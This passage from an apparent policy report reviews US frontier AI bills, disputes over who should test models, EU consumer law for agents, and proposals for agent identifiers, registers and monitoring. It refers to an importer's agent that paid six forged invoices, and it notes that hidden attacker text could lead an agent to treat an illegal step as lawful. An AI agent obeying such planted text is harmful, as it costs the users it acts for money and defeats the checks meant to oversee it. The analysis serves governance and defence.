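Regulators' capacity is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a different blueprint with mandatory assessments, warns that a requirement to test models before release is effective only to the extent that the agency can keep up with releases. That warning applies to these bills too. If the agency is slow, it must either delay safe models or approve models it has barely examined. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times its present budget.

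Supporters disagree about who should do the testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must start the testing because no private market for independent assurance exists yet, and that it can gradually hand the work over if one develops. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, prefers competing verifiers because he thinks fixed rules cannot keep pace with the technology.

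Verifiers could change their methods faster than an agency could, but they depend on developers for business. Under the July text, a developer chose and paid its own auditor, though neither could have a financial interest in the other. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, which gives it a reason to be strict. A government team seems the better choice for now because the United States has only about five frontier developers, so a verifier that loses one client loses about a fifth of its market.

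The bills are also slow compared with the technology. Most of SAFE AI's duties would begin 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Several new generations of models could come out in that time. The bill's emergency powers would cover part of the wait, but an official could only halt a model that somebody had recognised as dangerous.

A less obvious weakness in the July version of FRONTIER was that only Congress could extend it to capable models trained with less computation than its threshold. The threshold was the same as in the state laws, and the Commerce Department could raise it but not lower it.

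### The votes still needed

A bill normally has to pass a committee and then the full House and Senate in identical form before the president can sign it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The AI AGENT Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December, and its sponsors had asked experts for comments.

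Any bill this Congress does not pass will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Members could reintroduce it with the same text, but the legislative process would start over.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. The majority chooses committee chairs and decides which bills are considered, so the frontier bills, whose sponsors are nearly all Democrats, have a much better chance of reaching a vote. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who would normally become its chair, published her own framework on catastrophic AI risks in October.

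Even with those votes, a bill would probably need some Republican support in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. President Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. All three proposals would leave in place the kind of state rules that the White House wants Congress to displace. Maloy's support for SAFE AI therefore matters beyond her own vote, because she has signed on to a bill that expressly allows stricter state safeguards.

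### Proposals in Europe

The European debate over new rules for agents is at an earlier stage, with the UK's statutory code still in preparation and the European Parliament divided over liability. Some legal scholars want changes to older law. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises Christoph Busch's argument that EU consumer law assumes a human buyer who reads product information. A 14-day right to cancel still helps someone whose agent bought the wrong kettle, but a warning on the product page does not help if only software saw it. Busch wants policymakers to write consumer law for both humans and machines. That would protect shoppers but would not change the position of a business such as the importer.

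### Identifiers, registers and monitoring

Other researchers want to make agents easier to recognise and watch, whatever law applies to them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, examines identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The AI AGENT Act would put some of these ideas into law through its FTC register and NIST's standards. Each idea can usefully be tested against the case of the importer that lost €11,400 to six forged invoices.

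| Measure | What others would learn | What it needs to work | Effect on the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which agent is acting, and for whom | A digital signature that impostors cannot copy, and services that check it | Little, because the freight company's agent was genuine |
| Public register | Who is responsible for an agent | A body that verifies entries, and services that turn unregistered agents away | The importer could find the supplier afterwards |
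| Continuous monitoring | What an agent is doing now | Live records, limits on who sees them, and power to stop an action within seconds | It could have held the payments after the second or third invoice |

Identifiers and registers mostly help honest parties find each other. A criminal would not register an agent, so a register keeps criminals out only if websites refuse every unregistered agent, which would also exclude hobbyists and researchers. Monitoring could prevent more harm, but a company that watches an agent's every step also sees the user's mail, purchases and bank balance.

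Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a control inside the agent. According to The Regulatory Review, they want agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions even when their users would benefit, and they want the law to place duties directly on such agents without making them legal persons. If it worked, this control might prevent an intrusion like the one at the Australian fitness class, which no permission setting anticipated. But it depends on the model correctly identifying which law applies, and an attacker's hidden text might cause the model to classify an illegal step as lawful. The importer's agent would have had no reason to refuse to pay the six invoices, because paying them would not have appeared illegal.

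Someone also has to do the monitoring. The importer's bank sees the payments but not the messages that led to them, and the freight company sees only its own agent. The software company that runs the importer's agent sees both the messages and the payments, so it could most easily spot six identical customs storage bills arriving within a minute. The AI AGENT Act would require a company in that position to keep records for consumers, but apparently would not require anyone to read them in time to stop a payment.
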